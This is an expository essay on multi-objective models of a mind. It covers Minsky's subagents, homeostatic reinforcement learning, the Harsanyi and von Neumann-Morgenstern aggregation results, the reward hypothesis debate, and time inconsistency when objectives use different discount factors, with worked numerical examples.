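# One utility function or many interacting objectives: multi-objective models of a mind

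## One objective, several objectives, several subsystems

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, usually gives an agent a single utility function, which assigns a higher number to outcomes the agent prefers. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the agent compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability. Multi-objective models of a mind instead divide the agent into subsystems, parts that adjust their own variables or propose their own actions, and give several of these parts their own objectives. What the agent does then depends on how the parts affect one another and how their demands are combined into one action.

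The idea is at least as old as Plato, who divided the soul into parts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, stated its modern form in *The Society of Mind* (1986). *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to conversations between Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1970s. They and their students had built a robot that copied towers of children's blocks, and had found that no single method of seeing worked well alone. Minsky wrote in the book's *Prologue* that a mind consists of many small parts, "each mindless by itself". In his *Glossary and Bibliography*, he uses "single-agent fallacy" for the belief that thoughts and decisions start in one centre of control.

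Minsky's "agents" are much simpler than the agents of decision theory. He used the word for any part of a mind simple enough to understand, including parts that only switch other parts on. A subagent is a stronger concept because it is a subsystem to which someone ascribes preferences of its own. Minsky conceded in the glossary that nobody had yet simulated his theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough. Seventeen years later, Singh found that few people had tried to implement much of them.

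### An animal with two needs

Minsky gives a good example in *Cross-Exclusion*, a short section of the book. An animal finds food on the North Plain and water at South Lake, a long journey apart. It has one body, so it can walk in only one direction at a time.

A utility function for this animal assigns a number to each way its day could end. The economist Herbert Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed the elements of such a model: the actions open to the agent, the outcomes each could lead to, the probability of each outcome given the action, and a payoff for each outcome. Suppose a meal is worth 10 and a drink 6, the plain has food on half of all days, and the lake never dries up. Walking north to the plain then has an expected utility of 5 and walking south to the lake has 6, so the animal goes to drink. If food and water were both certain, ranking the outcomes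 would be enough to choose between them.

A loss function is a number that a learning or control process changes its own variables to reduce. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built one out of bodily needs. Each need has a setpoint, its ideal level, and the animal's "drive" is its distance from all the setpoints taken together. With *f* for the shortfall of food and *w* for the shortfall of water,

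D = (fⁿ + wⁿ)^(1/m),

where *n* and *m* are constants that fix how drive grows with need. If both constants are 1, an animal short of three units of food and two of water has a drive of 5.

Reward is the corresponding idea in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. It is a number that the learner receives at each time step. Keramati and Gutkin define it as the fall in drive, so a mouthful that cuts the food shortfall from three units to two earns a reward of 1, and a walk that leaves the animal one unit thirstier earns −1. The learner tries to maximise a discounted sum of these numbers,

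r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the same sum to feeding.

Loss and reward can describe the same animal. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, whenever γ is below 1, the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of drive. A version in separate time steps shows why. Each reward is the drive at one step minus the drive at the next. Multiply each reward by its power of γ, add them all up, and the total is

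D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal cannot change D₀, the drive it starts with, so it can raise the total only by lowering the sum in the second bracket. The result fails when γ equals 1, because the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last levels of drive count over any finite stretch. An animal that nearly died of thirst along the way would then score as well as one that drank promptly.

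Utility, drive and reward all put food and water on one scale. Someone who keeps the two apart gets a pair of numbers for each plan, as in this invented day:

| Plan for the day | Food gained | Water gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the North Plain | 8 | 0 |
| Half the day at each place | 3 | 3 |
| Stay at South Lake | 0 | 8 |
| Walk to and fro all day | 1 | 1 |

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one objective and at least as good on all the rest. Walking to and fro is not Pareto-optimal, since half a day at each place yields more of both. The other three plans are, and Pareto-optimality doesn't rank them. Simon discussed the same problem for a person comparing two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work, which have no common denominator. He noticed that a group of people has a problem of the same form, with one payoff for each member. He proposed setting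 a minimum for every component and accepting any option that reaches them all. If the animal needs at least two units of food and two of water, only the plan that spends half a day at each place is acceptable.

### One planner or two specialists

Three descriptions now fit the animal.

A mind may be one optimiser with one objective, such as living as long as possible. Hunger and thirst then matter to its choices the way the weather does, as facts that affect how long it will live.

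A mind may instead be one optimiser that weighs several objectives. It scores food and water separately, then combines the scores into a single number before it acts. This step is called scalarisation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, a 2024 paper, takes this "monolithic" approach to what it calls the classical two-resource problem. The combination need not be a plain sum. Keramati and Gutkin chose constants with *n* larger than *m* and *m* larger than 1, so each need changes the value of meeting the other. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a mouthful that cuts the food shortfall from two units to one earns a reward of 3 if the animal has had enough to drink, but only about 1.5 if it is also two units short of water.

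The animal may instead be several optimisers that share a body. Minsky's *Mental Proto-Specialists* begins with an engineer who lists an artificial animal's needs and builds a separate agency for each. Separating them completely would require a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet, so in most animals the specialists share organs. Sharing makes the specialists coupled, meaning that what one does changes what another should do to meet its objective. When Hunger walks north, for example, it carries Thirst further from a lake to the south. In *Motivation*, Minsky adds a less visible case, in which Hunger rearranges a shared memory to suit itself and damages something Thirst had come to depend on.

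The weighing planner and the specialists resolve conflict at different stages. According to *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), a monolithic learner resolves it in the reward, before any learning, while modules with separate rewards can resolve it later, by submitting action values (estimates of the discounted reward that would follow each action) to a process that selects one action. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, describes an extension of the homeostatic framework that gives each need an independent sub-agent. The selecting process need not be another mind. In Minsky's *Conflict*, the parts of a child's mind for building a tower and for smashing it conflict for so long that they weaken Play, the part above them both, and Eat or Sleep takes over.

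All three animals can make the same movements. Suppose Hunger assigns a value of 5 to a step north and 1 to a step south, while Thirst assigns 0 and 3. A process that adds these bids gets 5 for north and 4 for south, so the animal walks north. An animal with a single planner that adds the same four values also walks north, as does an animal with one objective that values north at 5 and south at 4. The movements match only if each subsystem correctly predicts what the body will do next. If Hunger calculates its bids as though it will always control the legs, the bids will be wrong and the animals may move differently.

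Even bad behaviour can fit both a model with several subsystems and a model with a single planner. Minsky describes an animal that always acts on its more urgent need. It walks to the plain and takes a bite, but then thirst outranks hunger, so it walks to the lake, takes a sip and turns back, hungrier and thirstier on every trip. This looks like a conflict between two specialists, but a single planner that always tried to reduce the larger shortfall would behave the same way. The remedy doesn't distinguish the two models either. Minsky proposed cross-exclusion, in which each specialist inhibits the others, so that a small lead grows until the leader shuts out its rivals and the animal can finish its meal. A single planner would also finish its meal if it looked far enough ahead to take the walk into account.

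Differences appear when circumstances change. If water becomes twice as important, specialists can keep their separate estimates while the selecting process changes its weights, but a planner that has stored only combined values has to relearn them. *Modularity benefits* suggests that exploration also differs. A module that loses control still goes wherever the winner goes, so if Hunger is outbid and the agent goes to the lake, Hunger might discover food there.

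### Two meanings of timescale

Hunger and Thirst may also work on different timescales, which can mean two things. One is that they have different time horizons. An objective's time horizon is how far ahead it effectively counts outcomes, and the discount factor γ sets it. Suppose a puddle one step away offers 4 units of water and a lake ten steps away offers 10. With γ at 0.9, the puddle is worth 3.6 and the lake about 3.5, so the animal stops at the puddle. With γ at 0.99, they are worth about 4 and 9, so it walks on to the lake. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten in the first case and a hundred in the second.

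Adjustment speed is how fast a subsystem changes its own variables. Suppose the lake has dried up but Thirst's estimate of the water there is still 10 units. If Thirst corrects its estimate by half the error at each visit, the estimate falls to 1.25 units after three visits. If it corrects by a tenth, the estimate is still 7.3. Adjustment speed does not depend on the discount factor. A subsystem that plans for next winter can revise its plans every minute, and one that considers only the next mouthful can hardly ever learn.

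Minsky considered one way to stop the animal from shuttling, which was to compare the urgencies less often. The winning specialist then controls the body for longer, although neither specialist plans any further ahead. The drawback is that the animal responds slowly to emergencies.

### Three claims about a mind

Someone who says that a mind consists of many objectives may mean that a model with several objectives predicts behaviour better than a model with one. They may instead mean that the brain or program contains parts with objectives of their own. Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft book chapter, describes parts with conflicting goals, whose conflicts sometimes end only when some of the parts are switched off. Or the claim may be about rationality, that an agent could be built this way without being defective. An economist can accept the claim about prediction without having any opinion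 about brains, and a neuroscientist can find the parts and still think they are badly designed.

An experiment on hungry and thirsty mice illustrates how evidence bears differently on these claims. Aristotle had asked whether a man equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and drink. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested this in fifteen mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*. Each mouse had a water spout and a liquid-food spout within equal reach, and its first lick after a signal determined which it got.

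Richman and colleagues compared the mice's choices with three strategies, and none fitted: satisfy one need completely and then the other, always serve the larger need, or choose at random. The mice fed or drank in long bouts and then switched abruptly. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that previous choice predicted the next one better than the size of the needs did. Minsky had thought that a dinner table, with food and drink both in reach, would remove the animal's difficulty. The mice had both in reach and still fed and drank in bouts, so the effort of a long walk cannot explain the bouts. Cross-exclusion explains the persistence, but in Minsky's version the leader stays in control until some strong outside influence dislodges it, and the mice switched without one.

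To study the mechanism, the team recorded neurons across the brain and found that about a fifth carried information about the coming choice before the signal arrived. When they stimulated thirst neurons with light, activity across the brain shifted on average towards the pattern that precedes drinking, even with no spout present. Their model has a single goal state that drifts, partly at random, over a landscape in which hunger and thirst each deepen a well. "Slow" and "fast" activity refer to adjustment speed; the experiment did not measure how far ahead a mouse plans. The results are good evidence that separate need signals act on a shared state, but weaker evidence for subagents, because neither need in the model forecasts outcomes or proposes an action.

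How mice behave does not establish how a rational mouse would behave, so the claim about rationality needs a different kind of argument, such as Keramati and Gutkin's proof. The proof identifies the behaviour that keeps a body closest to its setpoints, and an animal that behaves this way meets the standard whether one planner or two specialised subsystems control it. Simon's separate payoffs are a harder case, because an agent that cannot rank all its options has no maximum to aim for, and showing whether that is a fault takes further argument. The animal that walks between the plain and the lake until it collapses is easier to judge irrational, because it could have had more food and more water.

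## When several objectives reduce to one

The strongest argument for a single utility function is that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions already has one, whether or not it ever calculates it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved this for preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the conditions, or axioms, one by one:

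- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement, unlike the absence of any preference.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers a meal to a drink, it also prefers a coin that pays a meal on heads to one that pays a drink on heads, provided that both coins pay the same thing on tails.
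- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The independence axiom met with scepticism at first. The argument for it is that the two coins differ only in the prize for heads, and the agent already prefers one of those prizes to the other.

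The theorem concerns preferences, not machinery, so it applies to one planner and to two specialists alike.

### A weighted sum of the parts

The economist John Harsanyi extended the argument in 1955 from a person to a society, and it carries over to a mind if the members of the society are the mind's parts. Suppose that Hunger, Thirst and the whole animal each satisfy the four axioms. Add one more condition, Pareto indifference: whenever every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. Then the whole's utility is

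U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + c,

where u₁ and u₂ are the parts' utilities, w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights and c is a constant. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies the theorem in this form to the objectives of one agent.

The proof has three steps. First, each part satisfies the axioms, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility, and everything about a lottery that matters to the parts is captured by a pair of numbers, Hunger's expected utility and Thirst's. Second, Pareto indifference makes the whole indifferent between any two lotteries with the same pair, so the whole's expected utility depends only on the pair. Third, when a coin toss decides between two lotteries, the pair for the toss is the average of their two pairs, and the whole's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries, with both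 averages weighted by the coin's bias. A function that preserves these averages for every bias must be a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves the theorem with a table that has a row of utilities for each individual, or here each part of a mind, and a column for each option. If the rows differ enough, every preference that satisfies the axioms equals some weighted combination of them. With three options and three sufficiently different parts, for example, the theorem rules out no preferences. Finding weights that fit an animal's choices in such a case is no evidence that the parts exist.

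### Testing the premises

The premise about the parts is demanding because it requires thirst, for example, to have preferences over gambles, not just a level that rises and falls. The needs in Richman and colleagues' model of mice don't rank gambles, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The parts also have to agree on probabilities. Suppose a hill provides one unit of food in dry weather and one unit of water in rain. Hunger thinks dry weather is 90% likely, while Thirst thinks rain is 90% likely. Each expects 0.9 units of what it wants, so both are indifferent between the hill and a valley that is certain to provide 0.9 units of food and 0.9 of water. But the hill provides only one unit in total, while the valley provides 1.8, so a whole that weights food and water equally should prefer the valley. Pareto indifference would require the whole to be indifferent too, which would commit it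 to two forecasts that can't both be right. Parts that share one forecast avoid this problem.

Pareto indifference is otherwise mild enough to allow negative weights. *Consistent Aggregation* uses it for that reason: if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the group may want the opposite of what the sociopath wants. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds a strong Pareto condition, under which the whole prefers whatever benefits one part and harms none. This makes every weight positive. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still leave the whole's utility close to a weighted sum.

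Independence is harder to defend for the whole. An animal that applies a minimum like Simon's to averages will break the axiom. Suppose it wants as much food as possible, as long as its water averages at least one unit. It prefers plan A, with 2 units of food and 1 of water, to plan B, with 3 of food and no water. Now suppose a coin toss decides between each of these and plan C, with no food and 2 units of water. The toss between A and C averages 1 unit of food and 1.5 of water, and the toss between B and C averages 1.5 of food and 1 of water. Both meet the minimum, so the animal prefers the toss that includes B. Bowling and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal for an agent that maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

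*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves that even when preferences are not continuous or complete, adding up the parts' utilities still represents the whole's preferences, at least for finitely many parts. However, each utility may then have to be a matrix of numbers instead of a single number.

### From one utility to one reward

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

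Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between them. The four axioms then give each history a utility, which is easy to turn into a reward. The agent's reward at each step is the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history so far, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the right reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so an agent with limited memory might be unable to work it out.

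A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, and it requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step *t* at the start of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends on nothing but *t*:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

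It follows that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B), so this quantity is the same whatever comes after *t*. Call it r(t), the reward for the step. Then, for every history *h*,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has this form if and only if it satisfies all five axioms.

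An animal that wants one meal and one drink violates the fifth axiom. After a meal it prefers a drink to another meal, and after a drink it prefers a meal. The first step reverses the preference, but multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse its sign. Letting the animal observe its own shortfalls solves the problem, because eating when hungry and eating when full then count as different steps and can earn different rewards, as they do in Keramati and Gutkin's model. Objectives that discount the future at different rates also require a non-Markovian reward, according to *Consistent Aggregation*.

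### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that reward maximisation is enough to account for natural and artificial intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues objected to the assumption that this reward is a single number. They quote Silver and colleagues as holding that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem will also cover special cases such as learning with several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single number is the special case, because a list of rewards can have just one entry. They are right about that, but an agent with a long list of rewards still has to choose, and if its choices satisfy the axioms, one utility function describes them.

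Vamplew and colleagues' biological argument is weaker. They note that the brain values food more when the animal is hungry, so the trade-off between needs keeps changing, which they think limits any single-objective account. But in Keramati and Gutkin's model, drive is a single number and the trade-off changes in the same way. Vamplew and colleagues also grant that an agent with one reward could in theory develop several internal ones, just as evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals with hunger and thirst. Much of their case is therefore about design. They expect designers to find it easier to specify several objectives than to find one number that captures them all, and easier to diagnose a bad trade-off afterwards.

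Lexicographic priority is the hard case for Silver and colleagues. If water has absolute priority, the animal compares options by water alone and uses food only to break ties. Any chance of a drink, however small, then beats a certain meal, which violates continuity.

When the amount of water can vary continuously, no utility function of any shape represents this order. The animal prefers any amount of water with a meal to the same amount without one, so there must be a gap between the two utilities. Gaps for different amounts of water can't overlap, because more water without a meal beats less water with one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each amount of water would need its own fraction, but a continuous range contains more amounts than there are fractions. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, credits the impossibility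 result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

Within one problem, though, a large weight on the first objective can select the same action as a lexicographic order. Rodriguez-Soto considers three actions with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first reward has priority. The function 10x + y scores them 10, 1 and 11, so both methods select (1, 1). But they don't rank all outcomes the same way. By choosing among the actions at random, the agent can average (0.5, 0.5) or (0.49, 1). The lexicographic order ranks (0.5, 0.5) higher, while 10x + y scores it 5.5 and scores (0.49, 1) 5.9. The same weight may also fail in another problem. To select (1, 0) over (0.99, 5), the weight on *x* has to exceed 500.

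Rodriguez-Soto generalises the imitation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in any finite problem, a complete and transitive preference that has a best policy in every state shares its best policies with some utility function. His proof builds the function by giving positive numbers to the best results and zero to everything else, so whoever builds it must already know which results are best. The single number that Silver and colleagues propose is therefore enough for each such problem, but no single utility serves a lexicographic agent in all of them. How much this matters depends on how common absolute priorities are. An animal with an absolute priority for water would starve to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of losing a sip, so few bodily needs are likely to have absolute priority.

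### An option that no weights select

Weighted sums can fail even when neither need has priority. Suppose three plans provide (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) in food and water. If food has weight *w* and water has weight 1 − *w*, with *w* between 0 and 1, the plans score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so the weighted sum never selects the third plan, a compromise, even though it is Pareto-optimal. A rule that maximises the smaller of the two amounts scores the plans 0, 0 and 0.4, and selects the compromise. More generally, as Vamplew and colleagues describe, no weights favour an option that lies in a dent in the curve of best available trade-offs.

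The example counts against weighted sums of payoffs but not against a single utility function, because the smaller payoff, min(x, y), is still one number. It also doesn't refute Harsanyi, because he adds the parts' utilities, which may differ from amounts of food and water. If each part's utility is the square root of its payoff, the compromise scores about 0.63 + 0.63 = 1.26 with equal weights, while either extreme scores 1.

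### Averaging before scoring, or after

Now let the animal toss a fair coin between the two extreme plans. It gets (1, 0) or (0, 1), and (0.5, 0.5) on average. Whether the toss beats the compromise depends on when the animal applies its utility function. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three criteria:

- Scalarised expected returns (SER) is the utility of the average outcome. The toss scores min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5 and beats the compromise.
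- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is the average utility of whole runs. The toss scores 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the compromise wins.
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) applies the utility function to the payoffs at each step and adds up the results.

With only one step, RSR and ESR agree. Over two days without discounting, all three criteria come apart:

| Plan for two days | SER | ESR | RSR |
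|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once and keep to the result | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss again on the second day | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Food one day, water the next | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise on both days | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Tossing a coin and alternating get the same score under SER. Alternating scores highest under ESR, because each need is certain to end up with one unit. The compromise scores highest under RSR, because every other plan leaves one need with nothing each day. If the animal used a weighted sum with weights of one half, the first three plans would score 1 and the compromise 0.8 in every column. Any weighted sum gives a plan the same score under every criterion, because averaging and adding can be done in either order.

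The disagreement also arises with smooth utilities, not only with the abrupt min rule. *AETDICE* (2026) uses the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs. An even mixture of two extreme actions then scores log 25 under SER but only log 9 under ESR, while a compromise scores log 16 under both, so the mixture ranks first only under SER.

Each criterion suits different circumstances. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends SER when the same person uses a policy many times and the returns accumulate. It recommends ESR when each run matters separately, as for a patient who gets one course of treatment. Mertens and colleagues illustrate RSR with car crashes, where many light knocks don't add up to the injury from one heavy impact.

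They also simulated a workplace in which three employees of different skill rotate among three toxic tasks for 30 days. The ESR learner kept everyone near the monthly limit but sometimes exceeded the daily one. The SER learner protected the two more skilled employees by exposing the third more, and the RSR learner rarely moved anyone. The comparison is only suggestive because each criterion used a different learning algorithm, run with three random seeds, and RSR also used a different utility function.

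### What each criterion gives up

Harsanyi's theorem implies that an agent with a non-linear rule like min must break one of his premises, and in the coin toss the animal breaks independence. Under SER it scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0 each, so independence requires that a toss between them also be worth 0, but SER gives it 0.5. No reward can reproduce this preference, even one that depends on the whole history, because the expected reward of a toss always lies between the expected rewards of its two results. The animal may also regret the toss, because once the coin has landed on food, it would rather have the compromise.

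SER is easier to defend when the animal tosses again every day. Over a year, food and water would almost balance, so the average outcome would be close to what the body received.

ESR satisfies independence but violates Pareto indifference. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 for both Hunger and Thirst, so both are indifferent between it and a certain (0.5, 0.5). ESR scores the toss at 0 and the certain outcome at 0.5, which seems right for an animal that needs both food and water to survive. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the list of objectives omitted survival. If survival is added as a third objective equal to min(x, y) and given all the weight, the whole's utility is a weighted sum again, but Hunger and Thirst no longer contribute to it.

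ESR satisfies the four axioms, so it reduces to a single reward as long as the agent remembers what it has already received. In the plan that alternates food and water, the first day's meal leaves the smaller total at 0, so it earns no reward. A drink on the second day raises the smaller total to 1 and earns a reward of 1, whereas another meal would earn nothing. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a planning equation that tracks the time and the accumulated rewards in this way.

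An agent without this memory can abandon its own plan. In an example of Rodriguez-Soto's, an agent with the utility x² + y² first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The totals would be (1, 6) and (5, 4), with utilities of 37 and 41, so the best plan is to choose (4, 4). But at the second step, an agent that counts only future rewards compares 36 with 32 and chooses (0, 6). Memory prevents this reversal, but Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that the agent must keep receiving rewards after training ends to update its totals.

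If the whole agent satisfies the four axioms, it has one utility for each history, whatever its parts are like, and a reward that may depend on the entire history. If it also satisfies the fifth axiom, the reward can depend on the current step alone. The utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities only if the parts also satisfy the four axioms, they use the same probabilities as the whole, and the whole is indifferent whenever all the parts are. An agent that applies a rule like min to averages, or that gives one need absolute priority in every possible environment, has no such utility, although maximizing a single number may still give its best policy in a particular problem.

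## Objectives with different time horizons

A weighted sum of objectives reduces to one Markovian reward only if the objectives share a discount factor. Most research on learning with several objectives assumes that they do, according to *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which instead allows each objective its own factor. If the factors differ, an agent can repeatedly make a sensible plan and never carry it out.

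### A procrastinator

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Silviu Pitis gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so its time horizon is about two days. Work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its horizon is about ten days. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted play rewards to its discounted work rewards, which is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights.

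| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

From today's point of view, the best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, because playing today is worth 0.5 and working today 0.3, while playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27. The next morning, the values for that day are again 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent plays and puts off work for another day. It does this every day and ends up following the worst plan in the table.

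Neither objective causes this alone, since an agent that cared only about play or only about work would choose the same activity every day and keep to its plan. An agent with both objectives has to remember whether it has already played to follow the best plan. A Markovian reward can't depend on that, because every day in the example starts from the same state.

### Why no single discount factor fits

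Pitis proves that the problem is general. His theorem has five main premises:

- Rational parts: each objective satisfies the four axioms of expected utility.
- Rational whole: the agent's overall preference satisfies them too.
- Pareto indifference: the same condition as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Dynamic consistency: if two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers one today exactly when it will prefer the rest of that plan tomorrow. The parts and the whole must all meet this condition.
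- Unrestricted domain: the whole has a preference for every possible set of rational parts, including parts with different discount factors.

There is also a technical condition that every part has some influence on the whole. No method of combining the parts satisfies all of these conditions at once.

The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. Take two plans that begin with the same action. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the plans' values for the first and second part once that action is over. Before the action, the parts discount these differences to γ₁d₁ and γ₂d₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, the difference for the whole is then w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂. The other way is to combine first and discount afterwards. After the action, the difference for the whole is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, and dynamic consistency requires the whole to have a discount factor of its own, γ, for that step. The two results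 must agree:

w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ = γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

If the first part is indifferent between two plans, d₁ is 0 and γ must equal γ₂ for the equation to hold. Likewise, if the second part is indifferent, γ must equal γ₁. A single γ can meet both conditions only if the two parts have the same discount factor.

Pitis asks whether there might be an objectively correct discount factor to impose on every part, much as Harsanyi's theorem requires every part to use the same probabilities. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would also change what the agent is trying to do. In the procrastinator example, play gives more reward each day, and work is worth doing only because its rewards are discounted more slowly. If both had the same factor, whatever it was, the procrastinator would have no reason to work.

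A compromise factor has a different fault. The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider people who must all share one stream of consumption. Their example uses extreme discount factors for simplicity. With a factor of 0, only the first period counts, and with a factor of 1, all periods count equally. Here it is with concrete numbers:

| Consumption in three periods | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
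|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose a group has two members, one with each extreme discount factor, and adopts the average, 0.5. Both members prefer the second stream to the first, but the group prefers the first. Jackson and Yariv prove that any group utility function that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies their time-consistency condition must use one member's discount factor. If all members have different factors, that member is a dictator.

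Majority voting does not solve the problem either, because it can produce a cycle. If a third member has a discount factor of 0.5, majorities prefer the second stream to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third.

### Adding up discounters

A group can respect unanimity by adding up its members' values instead of averaging their discount factors. The sum then behaves like a discounter whose patience grows with delay. With factors of 0.5 and 0.9, equally weighted, a reward *t* steps away is worth

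D(t) = (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2

times its immediate value. One step of delay from now multiplies a reward's value by 0.70. Moving a reward from five steps away to six multiplies it by about 0.88, and from ten steps to eleven by about 0.90. The discount rate for a single step therefore falls from 30% to about 10%. The impatient part has almost stopped counting by then, so the patient part determines the trade-off.

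Jackson and Yariv give the example of a household of two people, Constantine and Patience, whose discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. If each can have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow, their combined discounted utilities are 10 + 10 = 20 and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the household takes the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the household prefers to wait for the 15. This pattern is called present bias. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum of such people's utilities has it if at least two people with positive weight have different discount factors.

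If discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic discount curve of the kind psychologists have fitted to the choices of people and animals. Averaging discounters who are each consistent can therefore produce the best-known model of inconsistent choice. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, applied their result to individuals and concluded that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent.

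Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine other people's time preferences. Each subject chose payments for a group using tokens of three colours, which stood for three periods. The exchange rate between tokens and money gave each recipient a known discount factor. About three-quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition.

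Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, objected to that definition, and their objection matters for minds as well as households. They separate three properties:

- Stationarity: on any given day, postponing two options equally does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Time invariance: the agent ranks future options the same way on every day.
- Time consistency: the agent still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out.

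Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A sum of objectives that discount the future differently cannot be stationary, so it can satisfy time invariance or time consistency, but not both. Subjects in the token experiment made each choice once and never revisited it, so the results are good evidence against stationarity but little evidence about whether anyone would abandon a plan. Testing that properly would require delivering the first period's payment and then asking the subject to choose again.

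### Weights that change

A mind can keep its plans if it gives up time invariance. The proof of Pitis's theorem used the same weights before and after the action. In his solution, the agent updates the weights after each step by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. Millner and Heal had derived the same rule for groups.

The procrastinator starts with weights of 1 for play and 1 for work. After a day, these weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing once more and then working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the procrastinator starts work as planned.

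This rule requires little memory. An agent that stored its whole history of work and play would have to distinguish 1,024 histories after ten days, but an agent following this rule needs only one extra number for each objective. Adding those numbers to the state makes the reward Markovian again, much as the hungry animal's reward became Markovian once the animal could observe its own shortfalls. The rule doesn't determine the overall discount factor, and Pitis regards how to choose it as an open question about values.

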